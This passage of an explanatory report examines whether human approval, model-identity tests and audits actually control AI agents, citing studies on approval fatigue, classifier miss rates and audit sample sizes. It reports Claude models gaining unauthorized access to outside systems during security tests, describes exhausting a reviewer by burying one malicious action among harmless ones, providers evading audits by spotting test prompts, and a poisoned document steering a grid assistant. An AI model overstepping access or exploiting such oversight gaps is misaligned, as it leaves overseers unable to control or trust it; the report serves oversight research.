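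Gateways can also change what the model reads. In a 25-turn conversation, GPT-4o on the official API recalled facts from earlier turns at the last two checkpoints in all five trials. Through one gateway, the model did so in only one or two trials. The gateway may have used a weaker model or dropped part of the conversation without notice. If a gateway dropped the refund policy from an agent's input, the shop's own logs would still show that the harness had sent it.

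*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers of model access, which it calls shadow APIs, and found 17 of them used across 187 research papers. Of the 24 endpoints (individual model connections) tested, 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical questions through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers tested. These services aren't typical of the providers a large company would use. The paper also warns that a failed check is evidence, but not proof, that the model was substituted, and that a passed check doesn't rule out substitution in later requests.

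### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Asking a model for its name doesn't work well as a check on which model a provider is running, because the provider can put a false name in the system prompt. Comparing individual answers with those from a known copy of the model doesn't work either. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to various APIs at settings that should remove randomness, and none of the answers exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

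They therefore used a statistical test, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares many answers at once. An auditor collects answers to the same prompts from endpoints A and B and calculates

MMD² = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

where S is the average number of positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the same endpoint match at 20 positions on average, but an answer from A and one from B match at only 14. Then MMD² = 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. If both endpoints served the same model in the same way, it would be about zero. To see whether 12 could be chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between A and B many times and counts how often the result is at least as large.

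This test is weak when the provider substitutes only some of the answers, because the expected MMD² is proportional to the square of the substituted share. If a fifth of B's answers come from the other model, the expected MMD² falls from 12 to 12 × 0.2² = 0.48. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, when a quantized model wrote 20% of the answers, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. Text classifiers distinguished quantized models from the originals no better than chance, although earlier work had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy.

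Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. They run their own copy of that model and give each answer a score:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it, and an answer's score is the sum of the surprise of its tokens. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test corrects for this by choosing the temperature that centres the scores on zero. It then counts the answers that score above 3. With 200 answers, it raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the type of request.

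When a different model wrote 10% of the 200 answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees.

The test sometimes misses a substitute that is closely related to the claimed model. With long answers, it almost never detected one provider's copy of Qwen3.6-27B being used in place of Qwen3.8-27B, even when the older model wrote a quarter of the answers. Heavily quantized copies usually passed the test when the answers were short. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so customers can't use it on closed models such as Claude. They can instead compare new answers with ones they saved earlier or collected from the official API.

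A change in reasoning effort can set off an alarm even when the provider hasn't swapped the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged a different model 78% of the time, a change in reasoning effort with the same model 61% of the time, and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. The agent's owner would also want to know about a change in reasoning effort, but it calls for a different repair than a swapped model does.

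A dishonest provider could also recognize test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Audits are harder to evade if their prompts look like ordinary traffic.

### Version pinning and hardware attestation

Pinning means requesting a fixed version of a model by its exact name, instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. This prevents routine updates from reaching the agent before anyone has tested them. But pinning still requires trusting the provider, which could quantize the model or change the software that runs it without changing the name.

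Hardware attestation gives stronger evidence. The provider runs the model in a protected part of the chip, which can produce a signed record of the software and weights it loaded. The customer compares this record with a published reference. In a test by Cai and colleagues on a small model, this protection reduced tokens per second by 15% with one request at a time and by about 3% with 64 at once.

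Attestation works only if the provider offers it and someone trustworthy publishes the reference measurement to check against. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Attestation doesn't protect against prompt injection, because a genuine model can still follow instructions on a stranger's web page.

None of these methods shows whether a change affects the agent's actions. A new model might write differently but make the same refund decisions, and a quantized copy might pass a text test but still choose the wrong card more often. To find out, a shop can regularly rerun a fixed set of refund cases in a simulated shop. Doing 100 runs each time would be enough to detect a rise in wrong refunds from 10% to 30%, but not from 10% to 12%.

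## Whether human approval changes what happens

Companies often rely on a person to catch what their other safeguards miss. The person may approve each refund or command before it goes ahead, or watch the agent and stop it if something goes wrong. Either way, the person has nominal control, but they have effective control only if the agent would sometimes have acted differently without them.

### In the loop and on the loop

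Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person "in the loop" from one "on the loop" by what happens if that person does nothing. The process can't produce a result without a person who is in the loop, whereas it runs by itself when the person is on the loop, though they can prevent, change or override the result.

Suppose refunds above $500 wait for a billing administrator's approval. The administrator is in the loop, and a refund isn't paid until they respond. If the refunds instead go out after ten minutes unless the administrator cancels them, the administrator is on the loop, and doing nothing lets the payment through.

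An administrator who clicks "approve" on every refund without reading it is still in the loop, because no refund can go out without the click. Baum and Laux don't count this as oversight, because their definition requires an overseer to be prepared to monitor the process and able to step in, so as to substantially reduce the risks. By that standard, an attentive person on the loop, who monitors refunds without having to approve each one, can protect customers better than an administrator who approves them unread.

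One person can also have both roles, for example by approving refunds while being responsible for noticing if the agent starts to misbehave. Baum and Laux think this creates conflicts of interest and encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. They recommend that someone independent also review the overall pattern of decisions.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

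Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only under four conditions:

1. Causal power: the person can do something that would avert the harm. A broken stop button gives them only a "pseudo-option".
2. Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to see that a risk is coming and which action would help. They don't need perfect knowledge.
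3. Self-control: they can choose that action and carry it out. Somebody overseeing a fleet of self-driving cars may find the job so dull that their mind wanders.
4. Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk. A supervisor whose bonus depends on clearing the refund queue may not.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three are enough to make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A company may name a supervisor as responsible for refunds, but if the supervisor gets only three seconds for each one, they can't find out what they are approving and so aren't fully responsible for it. People in that position seem to feel this themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

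In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An auditor needs this measure to see whether a supervisor makes a difference, and the four conditions to help explain why a supervisor doesn't. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so.

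### A score for the person's own contribution

If a machine's advice perfectly predicts what a supervisor will do, the supervisor seems to add nothing. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) turn this idea into a score between 0 and 1. Let Y be the machine's advice and X the person's choice.

The starting point is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

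H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each choice. If a supervisor approves half of all refunds, H(X) is 1 bit. If they approve every refund, it is 0, because there is nothing to be uncertain about.

The next quantity is H(X|Y), the uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once we know the advice. To get it, we calculate the entropy of the choice separately for each kind of advice, then average the results, weighted by how often each kind occurs. In Douer and Meyer's model, whatever uncertainty remains must come from the person, so the person's share is

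score = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Suppose an agent recommends paying half of all refund requests and rejecting the other half, and a supervisor follows both kinds of advice 90% of the time. The supervisor then pays half the refunds overall, so H(X) = 1. For either kind of advice, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.47

and the score is 0.47. If the supervisor follows the advice 99% of the time, the score falls to 0.08.

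| What the supervisor does | Score |
|---|---|
| Follows the advice 90% of the time | 0.47 |
| Follows it 99% of the time | 0.08 |
| Always follows it | 0 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 |

The supervisor overrules the agent in only 10% of cases, so a score of 0.47 doesn't mean that they decide 47% of the refunds. The coin-tosser gets a perfect score because ResQu measures independence from the machine, not good judgement.

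A low score is also ambiguous. An expert who reads every ticket and agrees with a very good agent 99% of the time scores 0.08, the same as someone who approves tickets without reading them and occasionally hits the wrong button. A tester would have to change the agent's recommendations to tell them apart. If the agent began recommending bad refunds, the expert would start refusing them, while the other supervisor would keep approving them.

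The score works badly for permission prompts. A coding agent asks for permission only when it is about to run a command, so its advice is always "approve". Because the advice never varies, it can't help predict the person's decision. H(X|Y) therefore equals H(X), and anyone who ever refuses scores 1, even if they refuse at random.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that sorts objects into targets and non-targets, with a perfectly rational operator who makes the final decision. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, the operator's score drops below 0.2, and at three times as good, it is close to zero. Without time pressure, the score is the same whether the operator must authorize each attack or can only abort it. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading. Their follow-up paper, *Theoretical,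 Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), reports laboratory tests in which people's scores were mostly close to the theoretical ones, except when less accurate participants used an accurate system.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the score at an Israeli dairy in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors is wrong and the detergent ruins the remaining milk.

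The operator correctly remembers whether a container should be full about 90% of the time. But the sensors are so reliable that even when the operator thinks an alert is false, there is a 99.8% chance that the container is empty. Going to look costs 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. When the operator doubts an alert, going to look therefore wastes about 748 shekels on average, while trusting the alert costs about 11. The best policy is always to obey the alert, and an operator who does so scores zero.

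(The dairy paper misprints the formula for the score. H(X|Y) equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the joint uncertainty about choice and advice. The paper subtracts H(X) instead. This doesn't affect the zero.)

The researchers then asked five employees about an operator who had obeyed a false alert and lost 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor thought the operator was fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker largely agreed. Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five answers are only anecdotal evidence. The score also can't capture the managers' valid point that the operator could have called the shift supervisor, who had filled that container half an hour earlier.

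### The planted-command experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of whether requiring human approval stops dangerous actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew it was a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

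The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the cases where the two disagreed allow us to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

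If a command ran only when both the tester and the classifier allowed it, 943 would have been stopped, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than with the testers alone but only 0.6 points more than with the classifier alone, so human approval made very little difference in this experiment once the classifier was there.

The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change.

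There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% rate applies to real work. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and anyone who suspects that an environment is disposable has little reason to protect it. Developers working on their own company's database would probably be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it sells a product that is more useful when it can run for hours without stopping.

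The comparison also counts only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, so we need to know how often the real one blocks safe commands. One customer, Gusto, reports that about 10% of its sessions included a block. The classifier therefore doesn't block everything, but we can't tell from this figure how many of the blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

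Even if careful developers caught these commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still miss more than half, so a vendor's bias would have to be very large to reverse the result. The test is much less informative about unusual or ambiguous commands, where a person who knows the project may have an advantage.

### Why people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work.

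Part of this difference comes from preference, since a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different one. Another part probably comes from how much information users get. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that prompts for single commands, the most common kind, give users the least information, often just the raw command on one line. Plans and previews of file changes give them much more. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, a user facing a command prompt has causal power but little epistemic access.

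*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

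Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Reading the code afterwards doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps people who use agents heavily are both more likely to hear about incidents and more likely to stop reading approval prompts, but the sample wasn't representative and the survey can't establish whether this is the reason.

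### Does experience make reviewers less careful?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Many reviews contain only comments, so the rates are low throughout. When Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews into ten stages, approval rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

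Yu and colleagues argue that the rise in approval wasn't due to improvements in the agents' code. Approval increased much more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, and the typical size of a submission hardly changed. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The reviewers who became more approving were also the ones who began to comment less, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that they were inspecting the code less.

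The last argument is the weakest, because better code also needs fewer comments from reviewers. A team that works with an agent for several months may also learn to give it better instructions, and that improvement would track the team's experience more closely than the date. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality, so they can't rule this out. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of fading attention, because the inserted commands were clearly dangerous. But the experiment covers a single session, while the reviewers' approvals rose over months.

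If attention does run out, asking for approval more often could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a reviewer whose reliability is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th and only 20% from the 65th on.

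Turan applied this to 125 hand-labelled actions, most of them deliberately difficult, and had a language model decide which ones to send to the reviewer. With C = 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, and 42% got through when the reviewer was sent only the riskiest 64%. Across the three values of C that Turan tried, the safest share of actions to send was between 64% and 72%.

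An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions tire the simulated reviewer enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. If it sends 26%, the attack doesn't begin to work until there are about 100 harmless actions.

Turan is clear that this is a model, not a study of people. The result that less review can be safer follows from assuming that reviewers start out perfect and then tire. Anthropic's testers started at about 17%, and reviewers like that aren't much of a safeguard however often actions are escalated to them. Turan's model is more relevant to prompts that people can understand and do read at first.

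### Has control moved somewhere better?

One reply is that people still exercise control, but by interrupting the agent instead of approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions with its coding agent and models. New users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

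Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, users move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" as they gain experience.

This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of closer supervision. Users who have switched off approval prompts can only object by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if attention stayed the same. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also can't stop a command that deletes a database in half a second. The developers in Wu and colleagues' study seem to understand this, since more than half of their answers about what would make them give agents more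 autonomy called for firm limits, visible behaviour or reversible actions.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice, including scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. Reading the code wasn't an option, so the operator had to find other points of control. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice and checked the account against six months of project records.

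Agents wrote the code and other agents reviewed it. The operator kept control of four things:

- the plan, which the operator approved or revised before an agent started work
- the lasting rules, because agents could propose lessons for future sessions but the operator decided which to keep
- the release, because each change went to a private test version that the operator tried out before approving it
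- access to real data, which the system's design kept out of the agents' reach

Human control is more likely to work at these points than over a stream of commands, because there are fewer decisions and the operator could understand most of them. An operator can try out a scheduling page without knowing how the code works. The data restriction doesn't depend on the operator's attention.

The arrangement failed where the operator had to rely on other software to see the result. Several backup monitors checked that backup steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so missing checks weren't counted. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified long-running work as a fault and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

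The operator responded by recreating known failures to see whether the checks would detect them. In a later outside comparison, the checks covered 69 of 84 items in four sets of security guidance. But this is one project with one operator, who also helped design the oversight, and there was no similar project with ordinary code review to compare it with. The case therefore shows that a person can exercise control at these points, but it doesn't show that doing so produces safer software.

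Auto mode moves the decision about each command from the user to a classifier whose rules Anthropic designs. Users can add actions that the classifier must never allow, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But the classifier's weights don't show users why it allowed a command. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents found that users often have to choose between repeatedly approving actions and accepting an opaque automated review.

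The classifier also makes mistakes. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes that it reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' outputs. The paper also reports Anthropic's figure of a 17% miss rate on real cases of agents overstepping. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People who review only those changes may have enough attention to do it properly.

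### Blaming the part that acts

After something goes wrong, the other people who have to work out who or what was in control have biases of their own. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on these judgments with participants in Britain and the United States. Each participant read a story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the losses.

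In the first experiment, a user asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking. The 50 participants gave the AI an average score of 80.4 and the user 42.2. In the second, some participants read a version in which the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, and they gave the user 82.0 and the AI 62.2. So when people assign blame, they consider who chose the harmful method, not only who acted last.

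The fifth experiment split the AI into a language model, which planned the steps and gave the instructions, and a tool, which carried them out:

| | User asked only for money | User ordered the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| User | 25.0 | 88.7 |
| Language model | 68.7 | 51.8 |
| Tool that carried out the steps | 78.4 | 56.7 |

When the user asked only for money, participants rated the tool, which moved the money, as more of a cause than the model that directed it. (The smaller gap in the other column could be chance.) But when they were asked how likely the losses would have been without each part, their answers for the model and the tool didn't differ significantly, so they apparently thought that removing either would have made about the same difference.

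Rating the tool in the story highly was defensible, since it retrieved the passwords by itself. But the description of the system also changed the rating of the human. The user's score was 50.9 in the second experiment, when the AI was described as a single thing, and 25.0 when it was described as having two parts, although the user had done the same thing. A company could make its staff look less responsible just by describing its agent in more detail.

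### Mistaking human prompts for autonomy

Observers can also credit an AI with something a person did. Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents there debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. Many people took this as a sign that AI systems were developing goals and a culture of their own.

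Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how much of this came from people. The agents ran on the OpenClaw harness, which wakes an agent on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any time, so human involvement should make the intervals between posts less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

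CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval

An agent with intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.18. An agent with intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same average but a CoV of 1.44. Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

The data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over 14 days. Only 9,838 agents had posted the five times needed for classification. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. Li also traced six viral phenomena, none of which began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that posted irregularly, one came from suggestions built into the platform, and one showed a mixed pattern.

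As a check, Li used a 44-hour shutdown after a security breach, when every agent lost its login and needed a person to reconnect it. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, much more than usual. This fits with people being closely involved with those accounts.

But the shutdown could also distort the measure. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap among 21 intervals, would have a CoV of 1.44 if the gap counted, which would make it look human-influenced. An agent may also post irregularly because it often finds nothing worth answering or because its server is unreliable. Signs of human involvement in the text of the posts, such as advertising, didn't match the timing classes either. The timing evidence is therefore too weak to support Li's description of the viral stories as overwhelmingly human-driven.

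Other evidence strongly suggests that humans were substantially involved. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed, and journalists found that people could post directly as any agent. But a person who prompts an agent to post may choose only when it posts, or the topic, or every word. An observer can't distinguish these cases from the timing of posts, and would need to see the prompts to know how much of Crustafarianism the models invented.

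## How an audit can detect that control has moved

A company can combine these methods into an audit that checks whether its agent's actions still depend on the parts that are supposed to control them. Researchers have tried most of the methods separately, but nobody has tested the whole procedure, so it's only a proposal:

1. Draw the intended control structure, showing who or what gives commands, and what information comes back.
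2. For each action that could do serious harm, state which parts should change it and which shouldn't.
3. Change one part, leave the others alone, and compare the result with that statement.
4. Repeat the tests after every change of model version, memory, tools or staff.

### Drawing the control structure

Safety engineers have a method for the first step, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It comes from the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to AI.

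In STPA, a controller gives commands, called control actions, to a process and receives feedback about the state of that process. The controller's beliefs about that state are its process model. If those beliefs are wrong, the controller can give a command that is sensible given what it believes but causes harm.

A shop's refund desk might look like this:

| Controller | Control action | Feedback | How its process model could be wrong |
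|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the refund policy and limits | Monthly refund totals | The totals look normal although the wrong people got the money |
| Billing administrator | Approves or refuses refunds above $500 | The agent's summary of the case | The summary leaves out that the request was late |
| Agent | Calls the refund function | Order records, tool results, its own notes | A note is out of date |
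| Gate | Blocks forbidden destinations | The order's payment history | A payment is missing from the history |

The drawing can reveal problems before anyone runs a test. Here, the administrator knows only what the agent puts in its summary, which gives the agent some control over the administrator's decisions. Showing the administrator the order records would reduce that control.

The next step in STPA is to identify how each control action could cause harm. The administrator might fail to refuse a bad refund, refuse a good one, or refuse one after the money has gone. They might also block all refunds during a fraud alert and lift the block too soon.

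Harm can occur even when no component is broken. Thapa and colleagues describe an electricity grid where an AI assistant helps operators handle incidents. An attacker alters a document the assistant relies on, so it recommends an unsafe switching action. The operator accepts the recommendation because time is short and it looks like normal procedure. The assistant and the operator both do their usual jobs, but with a wrong process model.

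Barrett and colleagues use STPA to find possible causes of lost control, not to measure whether anyone has lost it. They cite a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines its overseers, and passive loss, in which people stop overseeing it properly. A passive loss would not change the control structure diagram, so the company also needs tests to detect one.

Their analysis also covers only a simple control system. It doesn't cover systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training or design, or controllers that are part human and part AI, all of which they leave for later work. For a refund desk where an agent and an administrator decide together, the drawing is therefore a starting point and may miss some ways the desk could fail.

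### Making claims that can fail

To test whether the refund policy controls late refunds, an auditor needs a specific prediction, such as that the agent will refuse at least 90% of the 20-day-old requests it used to pay if the shop shortens the policy's deadline from 30 days to 14. The auditor should choose the percentage before running the test, because almost any result can be made to fit the claim afterwards.

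The claims should also cover parts that aren't supposed to affect the agent's decisions. For example, deleting the agent's notes should change no more than 5% of decisions on late requests. Without such claims, an audit could confirm that the policy still has some effect but miss a new influence that is just as strong.

The auditor can test the software parts in a simulated copy of the shop. To test the administrator, the auditor must plant bad refunds among the real tickets, with payment switched off for the planted ones. Replaying a recorded run can help explain a surprising result by finding the step where the agent went wrong.

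An agent may edit its notes every day, so a full audit after each change is impractical. The shop could rerun a small fixed set of cases every night and do the full audit when it changes the model, tools or staff, or every six months if nothing obvious has changed.

After the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, Anthropic adopted similar practices for its own product. It promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines in the prompt. It also plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version customers get, rather than a version for testing new features.

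The auditor's tools have to stay the same too. When Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that caused the deletion bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 did not. If an auditor scores January's runs with one model and July's with a better one, the agent could seem to get worse when only the scorer has changed. Rescoring January's runs with the new model would solve this, if the auditor has kept them.

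### Two audits of a refund agent

The numbers in this example are invented. A shop's agent pays refunds of up to $500 by itself and sends larger ones to a billing administrator. The policy says to refuse any request made more than 30 days after delivery. In January, an auditor runs 200 late requests for small refunds through a simulated copy of the shop, and the agent wrongly pays 8 of them. In July, it pays 62 of the 200.

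Since January, the agent has written 400 notes, the shop has edited the system prompt, and the shop has switched to a newer version of the model. The auditor tries putting the old parts back:

| Setup | Late requests paid, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| January, as deployed | 8 (4%) |
| July, as deployed | 62 (31%) |
| July, but with January's notes | 16 (8%) |
| July, but with January's notes and system prompt | 15 (7.5%) |
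| July, but with January's model | 50 (25%) |

Most of the change comes from the notes. Restoring the old notes removes 23 of the 27 percentage points, while restoring the old model removes only 6. Control over late refunds has therefore largely moved from the managers' written policy to the agent's own notes.

The auditor can then look for the note responsible by deleting half of the new notes, rerunning the test, and repeating the process on whichever half affects the result. This would find one note among 400 in about nine rounds. If several notes each contribute a little, the auditor would have to delete them in groups and compare the effects.

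A smaller difference remains. With January's notes and prompt, the agent pays 15 late requests instead of 8, although every part the auditor can read is the same as in January. The difference must come from something the auditor can't read, such as the new model's weights, or from chance. A gap this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time, so 200 runs are too few to tell which.

More runs can test whether the model change affected payments. The provider still offers the old model, so the auditor puts 1,000 new late requests through each version, using January's notes and prompt both times. The old model pays 41 of them and the new one pays 78. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 tries, so the gap very probably comes from the new model or from something else the provider changed along with it. A model-identity test might help show which.

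If the provider had withdrawn the old model, the auditor would have had only January's 200 runs for comparison. The difference between 8 in 200 and 78 in 1,000 isn't quite conclusive. The first audit therefore needs enough runs to support later comparisons, because it may be impossible to run the old model again.

The auditor also plants 105 bad refunds above $500 in the administrator's queue before each audit. The administrator refuses 80 in the first period and 55 in the second. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, but it has several possible causes. One is the length of the queue, which has grown by half since January. The shop could test this by giving the same administrator a shorter queue for a while and seeing whether the refusal rate recovers.

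Finally, the auditor redraws the control structure and finds a new way for money to go from the shop to customers. In April, the shop gave the agent a tool for issuing goodwill credits, and nobody connected it to the gate. The gate still blocks all 100 forbidden refunds that the auditor sends through it, but 7% of the money the shop gives back to customers now bypasses the gate. A test of the gate alone would not have shown this.

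### How many tests are enough

Suppose an administrator catches none of n planted refunds. If the true catch rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n tests produce no catches, the highest catch rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the rate that would give a 5% chance of that result. This is close to 3/n, so the catch rate could still be nearly 15% after 20 tests with no catches, but only about 3% after 100.

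By the same rule, a gate that blocks all 100 forbidden refunds in a test could in principle still fail 3% of the time. But a gate is ordinary code, so an auditor can learn more by reading it than by running another thousand tests.

Detecting a decline takes more tests than most companies would guess. In Anthropic's planted-command experiment, the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% during a session. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly this many tests in each period:

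n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For 17% and 5%, this gives

(0.867 + 0.365)² / 0.12² ≈ 105

That is about four planted refunds a week for six months. With only 20 tests per period, the auditor would expect three or four catches in the first period and one in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting a fall from 17% to 12% would take about 780 tests per period, so a small shop is unlikely to detect it.

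Rare behaviour takes more tests still. If an agent misbehaves in one case in 1,000, the chance of seeing this at least once in n runs is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If an agent misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average, an audit of 1,000 runs has only a 63% chance of catching it at least once, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs. These figures assume that each run is drawn at random from the cases the agent normally handles. If the agent misbehaves only when a customer pays in Swiss francs, running 100 refund cases paid in dollars 30 times each won't reveal it, even though that makes 3,000 runs.

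### What can defeat the audit

More data doesn't help an audit if the data comes from the wrong place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

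Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, it found a fourth incident in a set that its automated search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

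The fourth incident wasn't in the original 141,000 transcripts, so reading them more carefully wouldn't have uncovered it. An auditor should therefore check that the records are complete before calculating how many to sample.

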